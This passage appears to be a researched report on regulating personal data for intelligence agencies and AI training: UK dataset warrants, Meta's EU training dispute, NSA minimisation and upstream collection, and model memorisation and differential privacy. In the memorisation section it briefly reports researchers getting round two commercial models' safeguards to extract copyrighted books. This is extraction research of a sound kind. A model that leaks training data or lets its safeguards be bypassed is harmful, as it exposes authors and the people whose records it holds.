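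The agencies proposed lighter rules for datasets in which people have little or no expectation of privacy. They suggested judging this by the nature of the data, whether those people had made it public or agreed to its publication, whether it was published under editorial control or professional standards, and how much others had already used it publicly. News articles, academic papers, online encyclopaedias, podcasts and company registers would usually qualify. MI5 and MI6 estimated that about 20 per cent of their existing datasets would fall into the new category, and GCHQ estimated about 8 per cent of its own.

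Anderson concluded that the decision-maker should weigh all these criteria together. One option discussed at first was to treat meeting any one of them as enough, but he showed why that would be a mistake with the example of a hacked collection of intimate records dumped in an obscure corner of the internet. The collection is publicly available, but the people in it never agreed to that, no editor reviewed it and few people know it exists.

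Under the agencies' original plan, a senior manager would have approved each dataset internally. Anderson supported the lighter rules only if a Judicial Commissioner approved the classification in advance, because the agencies "will always have an interest" in putting a dataset into the less regulated category. He thought the judge's task could be narrow. The agency would explain why the dataset qualified, but would no longer have to prove that it had searched every part for sensitive material. Judges could also approve whole classes of dataset, and the agencies would then only have to notify a judge when they added a dataset to an approved class.

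Two campaign groups, Liberty and Privacy International, opposed any weakening of Part 7. They thought its safeguards were already inadequate, and Liberty objected to the bulk powers altogether. Privacy International argued that no technological change since 2016 had prevented the regime from meeting its aims, and that safeguards should become stronger. Anderson acknowledged that the agencies' increasingly sophisticated use of data was an argument for tighter regulation. But he found their operational reasons for relaxing Part 7 compelling and thought the change fairly minor, since it would affect few datasets and still leave the agencies under stricter rules than anyone else using the same material. American defence intelligence agencies, for instance, can use publicly available information without external review.

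Anderson's argument is persuasive for an archive of news articles. It is weaker for large collections of public material from which an agency could build a profile of someone's life, because the intrusion comes from combining and searching the records. He raised the intended use of the data as a possible further criterion, but the agencies had not developed a case on it and he did not pursue it.

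Parliament largely adopted the proposal in the Investigatory Powers (Amendment) Act 2024. The new Part 7A, in force since October 2024, applies if the people in a dataset "could have no, or only a low" reasonable expectation of privacy. The head of the agency, or someone acting for the head, authorises each dataset. A Judicial Commissioner must approve the decision first, except in urgent cases or when the dataset falls within a category that a commissioner has already approved. Anderson had recommended that a minister authorise those categories as well. Under the Act, the agency head authorises them instead, subject to a commissioner's approval, and ministers receive an annual report.

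The change made the agencies' category definitions more important. Shortly before Part 7A took effect, the agencies showed IPCO some draft category applications, and IPCO had concerns about the definitions. IPCO also disagreed in part with a passage in the government's draft code, which suggested that using data to build and test machine-learning models might be relevant to whether people had a low expectation of privacy in it. IPCO agreed that the intended use was relevant, but said that training a model did not in itself point to a low expectation of privacy and, depending on what the model was for, "might actually suggest the contrary".

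IPCO's distinction matters for training data in general. A translation model and a model that identifies faces could both learn from the same public photographs and captions, but the face model could let its owner find the people in the photographs. An assessment based only on where the photographs came from would treat the two projects alike.

The Commissioner's 2024 report covers only the first eleven weeks of Part 7A and doesn't give the number of authorisations, so it can't be used to check the agencies' estimates of 20 and 8 per cent. The campaign group Privacy International concludes in *Artificial Intelligence Agencies*, published in November 2026, that the Investigatory Powers Act leaves serious gaps in the regulation of the agencies' AI. The group had to rely on limited public information and on assumptions drawn from other countries, so its account of the law is more reliable than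 its account of what the agencies do.

A warrant to keep data also presupposes that the agency knows where its copies are. The Commissioner found that GCHQ had lost track of thousands of memory sticks, discs and other portable devices, some of which may contain data obtained under the Act (Martin, 2026, *British spy agency cannot account for thousands of data storage devices, watchdog says*). GCHQ said this was a record-keeping problem that it had since corrected.

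### Meta and the Irish regulator

The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's main privacy law, relies mostly on developers to assess their own plans for training on personal data and does not require them to get a permit. If the processing is likely to pose a high risk to people, the developer must first write an impact assessment. The developer also needs a legal basis, which for training is often "legitimate interests" rather than consent. To rely on legitimate interests, it has to show that it has a genuine interest, that it needs the data to pursue that interest, and that people's own interests and rights do not outweigh it.

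The law requires the developer to consult a regulator in advance only if the developer, in its own assessment, finds a high risk that it cannot reduce. So the developer largely decides whether anyone outside examines the plan before training begins. Anderson had refused to give British agencies that freedom even for their least sensitive datasets.

Many large technology companies talk to Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which leads their supervision across the EU because their European headquarters are in Ireland. The Data Protection Commission's *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Innovation* (2026) describes these talks as voluntary and separate from its formal inquiries. The aim is to influence a product's design before the company starts processing personal data.

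In May 2024 Meta told European users of Facebook and Instagram that from 26 June it would train its AI models on adults' public posts, photographs and comments. Its legal basis was legitimate interests, so anyone who disagreed had to submit an objection. Noyb, an Austrian privacy group, filed complaints in eleven countries, arguing that Meta should have to ask for consent. The Irish regulator held intensive discussions with Meta and, without issuing an order, announced on 14 June that the company had agreed to pause its plan.

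The regulator then asked the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, for an opinion on AI models. In December 2024 the board said that legitimate interests could be a lawful basis for training, depending on the facts of the case. It added that unlawful training could make the later use of a model unlawful. In April 2025 Meta announced that it would go ahead and would also train on people's conversations with its AI assistant.

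In May 2025 the Irish regulator listed the changes Meta had made, including clearer notices, a simpler objection form, more time for users to object, and measures to remove identifying details from the training data. The regulator also required Meta to report by October on how well the safeguards were working. A German consumer organisation asked a court in Cologne to block the training, but the judges refused on 23 May, and Meta started training four days later.

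The regulator had delayed the training by about eleven months and improved the terms for users. But Meta still trained on the public posts it wanted, using the legal basis it had originally chosen. The result resembles a surveillance application that the FISA Court modified rather than refused. Whether that was enough depends mainly on whether people should have to object or Meta should have to ask. Few people read notices about changes in terms, so a company that needs consent will obtain far less data than one that only has to offer an objection form. The form also does little for people who appear in other users' posts and never see the notice. Like the sister in Chicago, they are in the collection because of somebody else's communications.

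The talks with Meta were voluntary, but the regulator could have gone to court, as it did in August 2024 against X (formerly Twitter). X had already begun training its Grok models on Europeans' public posts. It agreed to suspend the processing while the case was before the Irish High Court, and in September it gave a permanent undertaking not to train Grok on the European posts it had collected between 7 May and 1 August. Meta had told the regulator about its plans before it started training, so they could negotiate over data that was not yet in a model.

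The regulator says its supervision of AI products has significantly improved compliance (Woollacott, 2026, *Ireland's DPC reports a 'significant' increase in AI-related engagements*). The Meta case supports this self-assessment on notices and objections, but when talks are voluntary, a company may not disclose the plan that most needs scrutiny.

### Which datasets would justify a permit

A permit would be least useful for a general crawl of the web. The applicant could describe billions of pages only in broad terms, and the person reviewing the application could do little more than approve the description. British agencies struggled to meet the requirements of Part 7 for this kind of data. Requiring one developer to wait would also protect few people if its competitors, at home or abroad, could download the same pages. General rules on what crawlers may copy and what developers must filter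 out would work better for these crawls.

The case for a permit is much stronger when only the developer holds the data. Chatbot conversations are the clearest example, since they can contain medical worries, family disputes or an employer's secrets. The developer can describe the collection and explain why it wants the data. Competitors can't train on those conversations while the developer waits for a permit, so the delay harms its competitive position less than a delay in using public web pages would. Office documents from contractors and patient records from a hospital raise similar issues, although a hospital might supply its records to several developers.

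The number of applications could be manageable. In 2024, British judges considered 159 applications for dataset warrants from three agencies with large and varied holdings. A regulator overseeing a few frontier developers might face a similar number if it required permits only for private or especially contentious collections. The regulator would need to approve the boundary between those collections and everything else, because developers, like intelligence agencies, would have an interest in classifying their data as harmless.

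The British privacy test would work poorly for datasets of pirated books. LibGen, the pirated library that Meta used, would probably count as data with a low expectation of privacy, because most of the books have been edited, they are widely known, and their authors wanted the public to read them. A regulator applying only this test would approve the collection, even though Meta copied the books without permission or payment. Under a permit system meant to protect authors, the regulator would also need to check whether the developer had a lawful copy and had tried to get a licence.

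The permit should also be limited to a stated purpose. A permit for Meta's test download of LibGen would not have covered its later decision to train on the books. Meta would have had to apply again, presenting its test results, its failed attempts to buy licences and its reasons for going ahead. At that point, deleting the files would still have kept the books out of the new model's weights. Someone other than Meta's chief executive would have made the final decision.

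## Minimisation rules inside intelligence agencies

A judge who approves surveillance in advance can't know which messages it will collect. The minimisation rules that the FISA Court approves each year are meant to govern how agencies handle those messages, but the agencies' own staff apply the rules.

### What the statute requires

Congress defined minimisation in the *Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act of 1978*, at 50 U.S.C. 1801(h). The Attorney General must adopt specific procedures reasonably designed for the kind of surveillance in question. These procedures must minimise the collection and retention of private information about Americans who have not consented, and prohibit its distribution, as far as is "consistent with the need of the United States" for foreign intelligence. An agency generally may not name an American in intelligence it distributes unless the name is needed to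 understand the intelligence or judge its importance. It may keep and share evidence of a crime for law enforcement. If an American turns up while an agency is monitoring a foreign government's own channels without a court order, the agency has 72 hours to get an order or stop using the material, unless somebody is in danger of death or serious injury.

Minimisation rules make allowance for the government's need for foreign intelligence, so they protect Americans less whenever the definition of foreign intelligence grows. In 2024 Congress expanded that definition to include the international trade in drugs that drive overdose deaths. Agencies could then justify keeping more messages involving Americans, although the definition of minimisation stayed the same.

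"American" here means a citizen, a permanent resident, a US company or an association with many members who are citizens or permanent residents. The shipping clerk in Lisbon is none of these, so most of the protections described below apply only to his sister in Chicago.

### One email under the rules

The NSA's *Minimization Procedures Used by the National Security Agency in Connection with Acquisitions* (2024) show what would happen to the clerk's email about arms smuggling and their mother's health.

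When the NSA collects communications, it must avoid irrelevant information as far as is reasonably feasible. It filters by account, so it collects the news about the mother along with the information about smuggling. It must also exclude messages whose sender and recipients are all in the United States. If the clerk had written his email while visiting Chicago, the NSA would have to destroy it once it recognised where he had been. Its director could still allow the NSA to keep the email by deciding in writing that the clerk had been a proper target and that the email contained, for example, significant foreign intelligence, evidence of a crime or a warning of serious harm.

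How long an agency keeps an email depends largely on whether anybody reads it. An analyst who opens a message involving an American and finds it clearly irrelevant must destroy it. The agency can keep an unread message for up to five years after the certification authorising its collection expires. Since a certification lasts up to a year, an email collected on the first day can be kept for about six years.

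The NSA could probably keep this email for longer because of the smuggling. It may retain an item past the limit if it determines that the item meets its retention standards, for instance because it is evidence of a crime that the NSA has passed to law enforcement. It would normally keep the lines about the mother too, since they are part of the same item. Other exceptions don't depend on the email's content. The NSA may keep an encrypted message while it is trying to decrypt it, and the five years begin only when it succeeds. The head of its operations directorate can extend the limit for a whole category of messages, in writing and with notice to the FISA Court. The Justice Department can have messages preserved for a lawsuit, although other staff then need special permission to see them.

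An analyst who reports on the smuggling must mask the sister's identity well enough that nobody can reasonably connect the information with her. A recipient who needs her name for official duties can have it if one of nine conditions applies, for example if she has consented, may be a foreign agent, or may be a target of foreign spies. If the email showed that she had agreed to store a shipment, the NSA could send her name to the FBI as evidence of a crime.

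The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2017) describes separate rules for searches. An NSA analyst who wants to search for the sister's address needs internal approval and a statement of facts explaining why the search is likely to return foreign intelligence. But an analyst who searches for her brother's address, or for the name of a ship, can find the same email without that approval.

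If the CIA, the FBI or the National Counterterrorism Center has asked for the clerk's communications, the NSA may also share the email with that agency raw, before anyone has removed information about Americans. Each agency that receives it then applies its own minimisation rules. The FBI, whose staff broke its search rules on a large scale until recent reforms, receives raw material on only about 3 per cent of targets, according to the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's *Report on the Surveillance Program Operated Pursuant to Section 702* (2026).

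Foreign governments normally get only reports that meet the masking standard. But if no NSA linguist could understand the clerk's Portuguese, the agency could give a foreign government the raw email to translate. The translators could use it only for translation and keep no permanent record. The NSA may also depart from any of these rules to respond to an immediate threat to life, and must report doing so.

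If the clerk had written only about his mother, the email's best chance of lasting five years would be for nobody to read it.

### The upstream ruling

The most thorough public test of these rules came in 2011 and concerned "upstream" collection, in which the NSA intercepts messages as they cross the internet's main cables. Upstream supplied about 9 per cent of the more than 250 million internet communications that the NSA acquired each year under Section 702. Through it, the NSA collected messages to and from targets, as well as messages "about" them, which mentioned a target's address in the text. If a woman in Chicago had emailed the clerk's address to a neighbour and the email had travelled over a foreign link, the NSA could have collected it.

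The NSA's equipment often could not separate one message from others travelling with it, so the agency collected them in bundles. When a webmail inbox loads, for example, many emails may arrive together, and the NSA collected all of them if one mentioned a target. These bundles led Judge Bates to reject the agency's rules.

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (3 October 2011) explains how Judge Bates assessed the scale of the NSA's domestic collection. The NSA had acquired about 13.25 million upstream transactions, its term for units of internet traffic, in the first half of the year. Its staff read a random sample of 50,440. About nine in ten held a single message, and the other 5,081 were bundles of several messages. Ten of the bundles contained a message sent entirely within the United States. The NSA estimated from this that it collected between 2,000 and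 10,000 bundles containing a domestic message each year.

The NSA gave the court no estimate for transactions with a single message, but said domestic messages should be no more common among them than among the bundles. So the court applied the rate for bundles, 10 in 5,081 or about 0.2 per cent, to some 11.9 million single messages. The result was about 23,000 domestic messages in six months, or as many as 46,000 a year. The often-repeated figure of tens of thousands of domestic messages therefore rests mostly on an upper limit.

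Bates found those single messages less troubling than their number suggests, because each mentioned a target and might well contain intelligence. He was more concerned about bundled messages that had nothing to do with any target. He estimated that these included tens of thousands a year to or from Americans or people in the United States, though nobody could give a precise figure. The NSA collected at least 1.3 million bundles a year from foreign users who were not targets. If only one in a hundred contained one American's message, those bundles alone would add more than 10,000 messages.

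Bates accepted the government's claim that it could not feasibly split the bundles of messages at intake, and he approved its limits on distribution, but he found the retention rules inadequate. An analyst who wanted one message from a bundle had no duty to examine the others. The bundle would go back into the database unmarked, for at least five years, and the next analyst would have to start again. Bates wrote that this "tends to maximize the retention" of irrelevant information, and held that it violated both the statute and the Fourth Amendment. The government argued that the protected messages were a tiny share of some 26.5 million transactions a year. Bates replied that the absolute number also mattered and was very large.

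He also noted that this was the third time in less than three years that the government had admitted substantially misrepresenting a major collection programme. In one of the earlier cases, the NSA had broken the rule on searching call records so often that the court thought the rule had "never functioned effectively".

The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2011) of 30 November approved rewritten rules that required the NSA to isolate any bundle whose user seemed to be in the United States or could not be located. Only specially trained analysts could open these bundles, and they had to destroy any that contained a domestic message. Bundles released to other analysts would carry a permanent mark. If an American's message had no connection to a target, analysts could use it only to counter an immediate threat to life. The NSA would keep upstream data for two years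 instead of five. It could not search that data by Americans' names or addresses, although the October ruling had just allowed such searches in the rest of its Section 702 data for the first time.

Upstream collection continued throughout. The Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court's *Memorandum Opinion* (2012) reports that the NSA later chose to delete all the upstream data it could identify as gathered before the new rules. The agency had a legal reason to do so, since knowingly using the product of unauthorised surveillance is a crime. It also told the recipients of some reports based on the data not to use the reports further without its permission.

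### The end of "about" collection

For years, NSA analysts broke the ban on searching upstream data for information about Americans. In October 2016, the government told the court that these searches had been far more common than it had previously disclosed. The NSA's inspector general had found improper searches in the first three months of 2015, and early results from other reviews suggested that the problem was widespread in every period they covered. Judge Rosemary Collyer criticised the agency's institutional "lack of candor" because it had not mentioned these reviews at a hearing three weeks before the disclosure.

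The NSA mainly blamed human error, but the design of its systems made errors likely. Some tools searched several databases at once and included upstream data unless the analyst remembered to exclude it. In March 2017, five months after the disclosure, the NSA was still trying to identify every system that held upstream data. In April it reported that it had labelled some upstream messages as coming from email companies, which probably exposed them to searches that the rules forbade. An agency can't apply a rule to one kind of data if it doesn't know where that data is.

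On 30 March 2017 the government proposed a different solution. The NSA would stop collecting messages that were merely about a target, and would take bundles only when the target was the person sending or receiving them. It would also destroy the raw upstream data it already held, but keep reports, transcripts and some other records made from it. Collyer approved the plan on 26 April. Two days later, the NSA (2017) said in a public statement about the change that it immediately reports incidents to oversight bodies. That claim is hard to reconcile with Collyer's account of the October hearing.

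Congress has since prohibited "about" collection by statute, and the Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board's staff found in 2026 that it had not resumed. Two of the 2011 safeguards no longer apply. Collyer lifted the ban on searching upstream data for information about Americans, reasoning that the data would no longer contain the most troubling messages. By 2024 the retention limit for upstream data was back to five years.

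The NSA gave up part of its collection in 2017 after more than five years of trying to manage it with rules on use. In 2011 it had told the court that it could not get some of the intelligence in the bundled communications any other way. The episode suggests that an agency will call a category of data indispensable until handling it properly becomes too difficult.

### Collecting first and judging relevance later

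Critics object that minimisation mainly governs use, so an agency can obey it while collecting on an enormous scale. Just Security's *AI and Warrantless Foreign Intelligence Surveillance* (2026), by an author from the Brennan Center, gives the extreme example of SOMALGET, a programme under Executive Order 12333 in which the NSA recorded virtually every mobile phone call in the Bahamas and kept the recordings for 30 days at a time. The agencies have minimisation rules for data collected under the order, but masking an American's name in a report does not reduce the number of calls recorded.

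The same difficulty arises under Section 702, even though it requires individual targets. In February 2025 the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Court ruled on the first certification devoted to drug trafficking, whose targets need no connection to a foreign government or terrorist group. The court's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), issued a month later, repeats its finding that many of the messages collected were "virtually guaranteed" not to be foreign intelligence, and that some would concern Americans. The court found parts of the search and minimisation rules inadequate. It later approved the certification with procedures that stress the stricter test for Americans, under which information about them must be necessary to countering the drug trade, not merely related to it. Here too, the judges responded to broad collection by tightening the rules on how the data was handled afterwards.

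The agencies reply that they can judge relevance only after collection. This is persuasive for a target's own correspondence. When the clerk first emails an unfamiliar address in Chicago, it could belong to his sister or to a buyer, and the NSA has to look at the email to find out. The oversight board's staff add that the programme is valuable and that the agencies choose their targets lawfully. In 2025, 63 per cent of the articles in the president's daily intelligence briefing contained Section 702 information reported by the NSA. From 2021 to 2024, the agency followed its targeting rules at least 99.82 per cent of the time. But that rate covers only the choice of targets, so even a perfect rate would not limit how many Americans' messages are in the database.

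The reply is much weaker for the bundled messages of 2011, which had no link to a target and which Bates considered highly unlikely to contain intelligence. It is also a better reason to read each message than to store it for five years. An agency could promptly read what it collects and delete what is irrelevant. The agency would probably answer that an email can become relevant later, when another investigation turns up the sister's name. That may be true, but it is equally true after ten or twenty years, so it can't explain where the limit should be.

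### What language models do to the rules

The Brennan Center author mainly argues in Just Security that the rules on retention, masking and searches become weaker when agencies run large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, on these databases. Most information about how much the agencies already do this is secret. Congress has not addressed the practice, and any ruling by the FISA Court remains classified. Readers can still compare the claims with the NSA's published rules.

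Just Security argues that the five-year retention limit worked partly because people could review only a limited amount. A model could write a plausible intelligence justification for millions of messages, and the officials who approve extensions could not examine them all. Analysts might also mark more messages as potentially useful, hoping a model would later find a connection they had missed.

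The NSA's rules partly guard against this. An extension by the head of operations must cover a specific category for a specified period, and the court is told of each one, so the judges would notice if there were many. It is easier to keep messages by deciding, one at a time, that each meets the retention standards. The rules do not limit how many of these decisions an employee may make in a day, or how far the employee may rely on a model's suggestion. The same model could instead pick out irrelevant messages involving Americans that nobody has opened, so that the NSA could delete them years early. Agencies have less reason to use it that way, since they gain little from deletion.

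The claim about masking is the most convincing. The agency records every request for a masked name, but a model that processes many reports together might infer the name from the details without a request. Suppose one report mentions that a Lisbon shipping clerk has a relative in Chicago, and another mentions that the relative visited Portugal in May. A model that could also search public social media might identify the relative from those details alone. A determined analyst could already do this for one person, but a model could do it for thousands. It could also identify the wrong person and bring suspicion on them. The evidence comes from studies of re-identification in other kinds of data, so nobody outside the agencies knows how well it works on masked intelligence reports.

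The NSA's standard requires that nobody can "reasonably" connect the information with an identifiable American. What counts as reasonable changes as tools improve, so a report that met the standard in 2015 might not meet it now. If the NSA took the standard seriously, it would have to remove more detail from new reports and restrict the use of AI models on old ones.

The third claim is that using a model gets around the extra rules for searches about Americans, which apply when somebody enters an American's name, number or address. A model matches meaning, so an analyst could ask who is organising a protest and receive an American's messages without entering any identifier. Just Security concludes that giving a model access to all the collected messages of Americans can bypass the limits on reaching particular people.

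Part of this problem predates language models. Bates observed in 2011 that any search might return information about Americans, and a search for the clerk's ship would always have found his sister's email. The argument also gives too little weight to the general rule that every search must be reasonably likely to retrieve foreign intelligence. A question about a domestic protest would usually break that rule, even if it named no one. The NSA also cannot easily dismiss a model's work as routine data handling. Its definition of "processing" covers machines that label or organise messages, but excludes a machine that produces information and uses it in intelligence analysis, even if no human inspects the data.

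The claim is right about the trigger, however, because the approval and the written justification depend on the search term, and a model makes the term much less important. Logging queries would help only partly. The Privacy and Civil Liberties Oversight Board found that when the NSA ran a later and narrower programme for call records, it logged every query for a human auditor to review. An auditor who sees only the question an analyst asked a model would not learn whose messages the model processed to produce the answer. A rule triggered by results would fit better. It would require approval before the system shows an analyst an American's messages.

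Such a change would be hardest to secure for data collected under Executive Order 12333, because no court reviews the rules. The FBI has no specific rules for searching that data for information about Americans, only a general requirement that its activities be lawful and serve a "valid purpose".

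## Whether minimisation can work on a trained model

An agency can delete the Lisbon clerk's email, mask his sister's name or restrict searches for her address, because the email is a separate item in a known place. Suppose the agency also uses the email, with a million other messages, to fine-tune a language model. Fine-tuning slightly changes the model's weights, and each weight reflects many messages. When the retention period ends, the agency can delete the email, but it can't find a corresponding part of the model to delete.

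American agencies got their first common rules for this situation in November 2024, when the Office of the Director of National Intelligence released interim guidance from the Intelligence Community (2024), a group of eighteen agencies that includes the NSA and the CIA. The guidance explains how the agencies' existing rules under Executive Order 12333 apply to foundation models, which learn from broad data and can do many different tasks.

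### The agencies' interim guidance

Under the guidance, an agency that buys a model generally does not "collect" the data the developer trained it on, even if that data includes information about Americans. This can change if the agency can recover the data in its original form, for instance by reverse-engineering the model, and has the authority and intention to do so.

The guidance is stricter about fine-tuning. An agency that fine-tunes a model on protected data it has collected must follow its own rules on using, searching, keeping and sharing that data. If the data came from FISA surveillance, the agency must also coordinate with the Justice Department and ODNI. The same requirements apply to "augmentation", in which the agency connects the model to a database without changing the model's weights.

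A prompt can count as collection too. If a model returns information the agency doesn't already hold, and an employee copies, saves or uses it, the agency should presume it has collected that information. Search rules may also apply to prompts. For example, if an agency fine-tunes a model on data collected under Executive Order 12333, analysts must follow that order's search rules when they prompt the model.

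Government lawyers were supposed to review the guidance every six months. They have published no revision, and the Intelligence Community still lists it on its website as interim.

### Feldman's objection

Feldman (2026), in *The Collection Fallacy*, approves of the rule on buying models but argues that the rules on fine-tuning make no sense for weights. He tests them against the Defense Department's procedures, which allow unevaluated information about Americans to be kept for at most five years. If one training document reaches that limit, the agency may have to discard the whole model. The department may share such information only with people who need it, so everybody who uses the model might need clearance to see every training document. An agency might share only part of a file, but it cannot do that with a model. A search rule presupposes stored records, whereas a model responds to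 a prompt by generating new text.

Feldman expects cautious agency lawyers to avoid fine-tuning altogether. Their agencies would then depend on commercial models that they cannot inspect or adapt, or on augmentation, which he considers slower and often less capable. He argues that "compliance should attach to what the user sees". He therefore proposes a safe harbour, an exemption for agencies that show a model does not memorise protected data, have testers attack it to find leaks, and filter personal information from its answers.

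Feldman overstates the retention problem when he presents a choice between discarding the model and ignoring the rule. An agency that fine-tunes a model still has the original, so it can repeat the fine-tuning without the expired documents, at a small fraction of the cost of training a model from scratch. It could also store the changes learned from each year's data as a separate set of add-on weights, known as an adapter, and delete each adapter when its data expires. Augmentation fits the old rules better still, because the clerk's email stays in a database where staff can find and delete it. Any of these options would cost some money or make the model perform somewhat worse.

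The objection about sharing is harder to answer, because separate models for every level of access would be expensive. The case for exempting agencies from that rule depends on Feldman's claim that a properly designed model cannot reproduce particular training records on demand. He acknowledges that models sometimes memorise passages but thinks technical safeguards can manage the risk.

### How much models memorise

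Researchers measure memorisation mainly by extraction, which means getting the model to reproduce a piece of its training data. They usually require a match of at least 50 tokens, or about 37 words, because shorter matches can arise by chance (Cooper, 2026, *Playing Whack-a-Mole with misconceptions about memorization, extraction, and copyright*).

A model can memorise only a limited amount of its training data. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) estimated in *How much do language models memorize?* that GPT-style models can hold about 3.6 bits per weight. They trained hundreds of models on datasets of increasing size. The models memorised data until they reached that capacity, then memorised less as they began to learn general patterns.

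By that estimate, a model with 27 billion weights could hold about 97 billion bits. If it were trained on 13 trillion tokens, that would be less than a hundredth of a bit per token, too little to store most of the training text. But a novel of 500,000 characters compresses to very roughly 500,000 bits, so the same weights could hold almost 200,000 novels if they held nothing else. The calculation is rough because the largest model Morris and colleagues trained had only 1.5 billion weights. It supports Feldman's premise for the average record, but the model could still have memorised any particular record.

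Some models have memorised whole books. In *Extracting books from production language models* (2026), Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues describe trying to extract books from four commercial models in August and September 2025. They counted only near-exact passages of at least 100 words. In their best runs on *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone*, they recovered 95.8 per cent of the book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8 per cent from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3 per cent from Grok 3 and 4.0 per cent from GPT-4.1. A plain request to continue the text worked on Gemini and Grok, but the researchers had to get round the safeguards of the other two.

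Those are exceptional results for a very famous book. Most attempts on copyrighted books yielded 10 per cent or less. The settings differed between models, so the figures can't be used to rank them, and developers have since replaced all four. The study still disproves any general claim that commercial models can't reproduce long passages of their training data.

Fine-tuning can make a model reproduce memorised text that it did not reproduce before. In *Alignment Whack-a-Mole*, Liu, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three commercial models to expand plot summaries into full prose, then gave them summaries of books that were not in the fine-tuning data. Before fine-tuning, GPT-4o reproduced no more than 26 consecutive words of the test books. Afterwards, the models produced exact passages of more than 460 words. Fine-tuning only on Haruki Murakami's novels was enough to make the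 models reproduce text by more than 30 other authors.

Liu and colleagues also reported that the models reproduced up to 85 to 90 per cent of some books, a figure Cooper disputes. They counted any run of five matching words, so a phrase as ordinary as "two cups on the table" could qualify. They generated 100 answers for every excerpt, about 100 times as much text as the book contained, and counted a match in any answer. The summaries could also give away some of the wording, although Liu and colleagues tried to remove such overlaps. Cooper co-wrote the study by Ahmed and colleagues, which used a rival measure, and so is not neutral, but the objection to five-word matches is sound.

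A later version of the paper by Liu and colleagues includes control comparisons and a breakdown of matches by length. When they tested models on authors absent from the fine-tuning data, matches covered 48.5 per cent of the text on average. Only 5.6 per cent of that coverage, or less than 3 per cent of the text, came from passages of more than 50 words. Yet for Neil Gaiman's *Coraline*, such passages covered 69 per cent of the book. Cooper agrees that some models have memorised enormous amounts of copyrighted text and that fine-tuning can expose it.

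Feldman's premise therefore holds for most records and fails for some, and nobody can reliably tell in advance which ones. Famous books are an extreme case because they appear in training data many times, in whole or in part, while the sister's email would probably appear once. But Feldman notes that models also tend to memorise unusual text, and an intelligence agency's files contain many unusual names and account numbers.

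The experiments also show a weakness in his safe harbour. GPT-4o would have passed a simple leak test before Liu and colleagues fine-tuned it, and fine-tuning is what the agencies want to do. Testers would need to attack the model after further fine-tuning and with full access to its weights. Even then, failing to extract a record would not prove that the model no longer contained it.

### Removing data before training

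Minimisation is most reliable before training starts, because a model cannot memorise a text if every copy is left out of its training data. If the developer excludes the nurse's website but a magazine has reprinted her essay, the model may still learn from the reprint.

Liu and colleagues found indirect evidence that excluding a source can greatly reduce memorisation. They searched two web collections, containing more than eight trillion tokens, for the passages they had extracted from the models. About 61 per cent of the passages were missing from both, as were 90 per cent of those longer than 150 words. But 80 of the 81 test books were in LibGen or Books3, another pirated collection. The models had probably learned the long passages from complete copies of the books. If so, excluding the pirated libraries would have prevented much of the memorisation, while still allowing the models to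 train on reviews and quotations from the open web.

Removing duplicates is cheaper and harder to object to. In 2022 Katherine Lee and colleagues found a 61-word sentence that appeared more than 60,000 times in a widely used web dataset. Models trained on data without the duplicates produced memorised passages about ten times less often. They also needed fewer training steps to reach the same or better accuracy, so developers have a selfish reason to remove duplicates. Quotations and slightly different editions are harder to catch, which may partly explain why models still memorise popular books.

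Developers can also remove personal data from training text. Software easily recognises telephone numbers and email addresses, and can replace many names. It is much worse at recognising when a combination of details identifies someone, such as a shipping clerk in Lisbon with a sick mother and a sister in Chicago. Removing every such detail would also remove much of what makes the text useful for training. Google filtered certain personal information out of the data for its Gemma models, but the ordinary versions still memorised some of the remaining text.

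### Differential privacy

Differential privacy limits how much any one record can change the result of training. Let M be a training procedure with some randomness in it, and let D and D′ be two datasets that are identical except that one record is missing from D′. M satisfies (ε, δ)-differential privacy if, for every such pair and for every set S of possible models,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S] + δ

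and the same holds with D and D′ exchanged. The smaller ε is, the less the record can matter. The term δ is a tiny allowance for cases in which the main limit fails.

Suppose a test for whether a model was trained on the nurse's essay gives a false positive for 1 per cent of models trained without it. If ε is 0.1, the test can be positive for at most about 1.1 per cent of models trained on the essay, so it is almost useless. If ε is 2, the limit rises to about 7.4 per cent, because e² is about 7.4. The test would still miss most models trained on the essay, but a positive result would be meaningful evidence.

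To achieve this, a developer changes the step that adjusts the weights. For each training sequence, software calculates the adjustment that would reduce the model's error, and shrinks it if it exceeds a fixed size. The software adds up the adjustments for a large batch of sequences and adds random noise to the total. The noise is about as large as the most that one sequence can contribute, so it hides each sequence's contribution. When thousands of sequences share a pattern, their combined adjustment is much larger than the noise, so the model can still learn the pattern.

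In *VaultGemma*, Sinha, Mesnard, McKenna and colleagues (2025) used this method to train a Google model with one billion weights from scratch. They set ε at no more than 2 and δ at about one in nine billion, and used batches of about 518,000 sequences. When they gave the model the beginnings of about a million samples of its training text, they detected no memorisation, whereas every earlier Gemma model had shown some.

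On most tests, the model did much worse than Gemma 3, an ordinary Google model of the same size. The table shows percentage scores and includes GPT-2, a model from 2019.

| Test | VaultGemma 1B | Gemma 3 1B | GPT-2 1.5B |
|---|---|---|---|
| School science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a plausible ending (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | not given |
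| General knowledge (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

Sinha and colleagues conclude that private training now produces models about as useful as ordinary ones from roughly five years earlier. The comparison with Gemma 3 may exaggerate how much private training reduces usefulness, because they used an older training recipe. But their model is tiny by current standards, and nobody has published a frontier model trained this way from scratch.

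The loss was greatest in general knowledge, probably because many facts appear in only a few documents. A method that stops a model from depending on any one document will make it worse at learning those facts. The computer scientist Vitaly Feldman proved a version of this in 2020, showing that when rare cases make up much of the data, a learner must memorise some of them to be as accurate as possible. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (2026) examines whether private training also makes models state more falsehoods.

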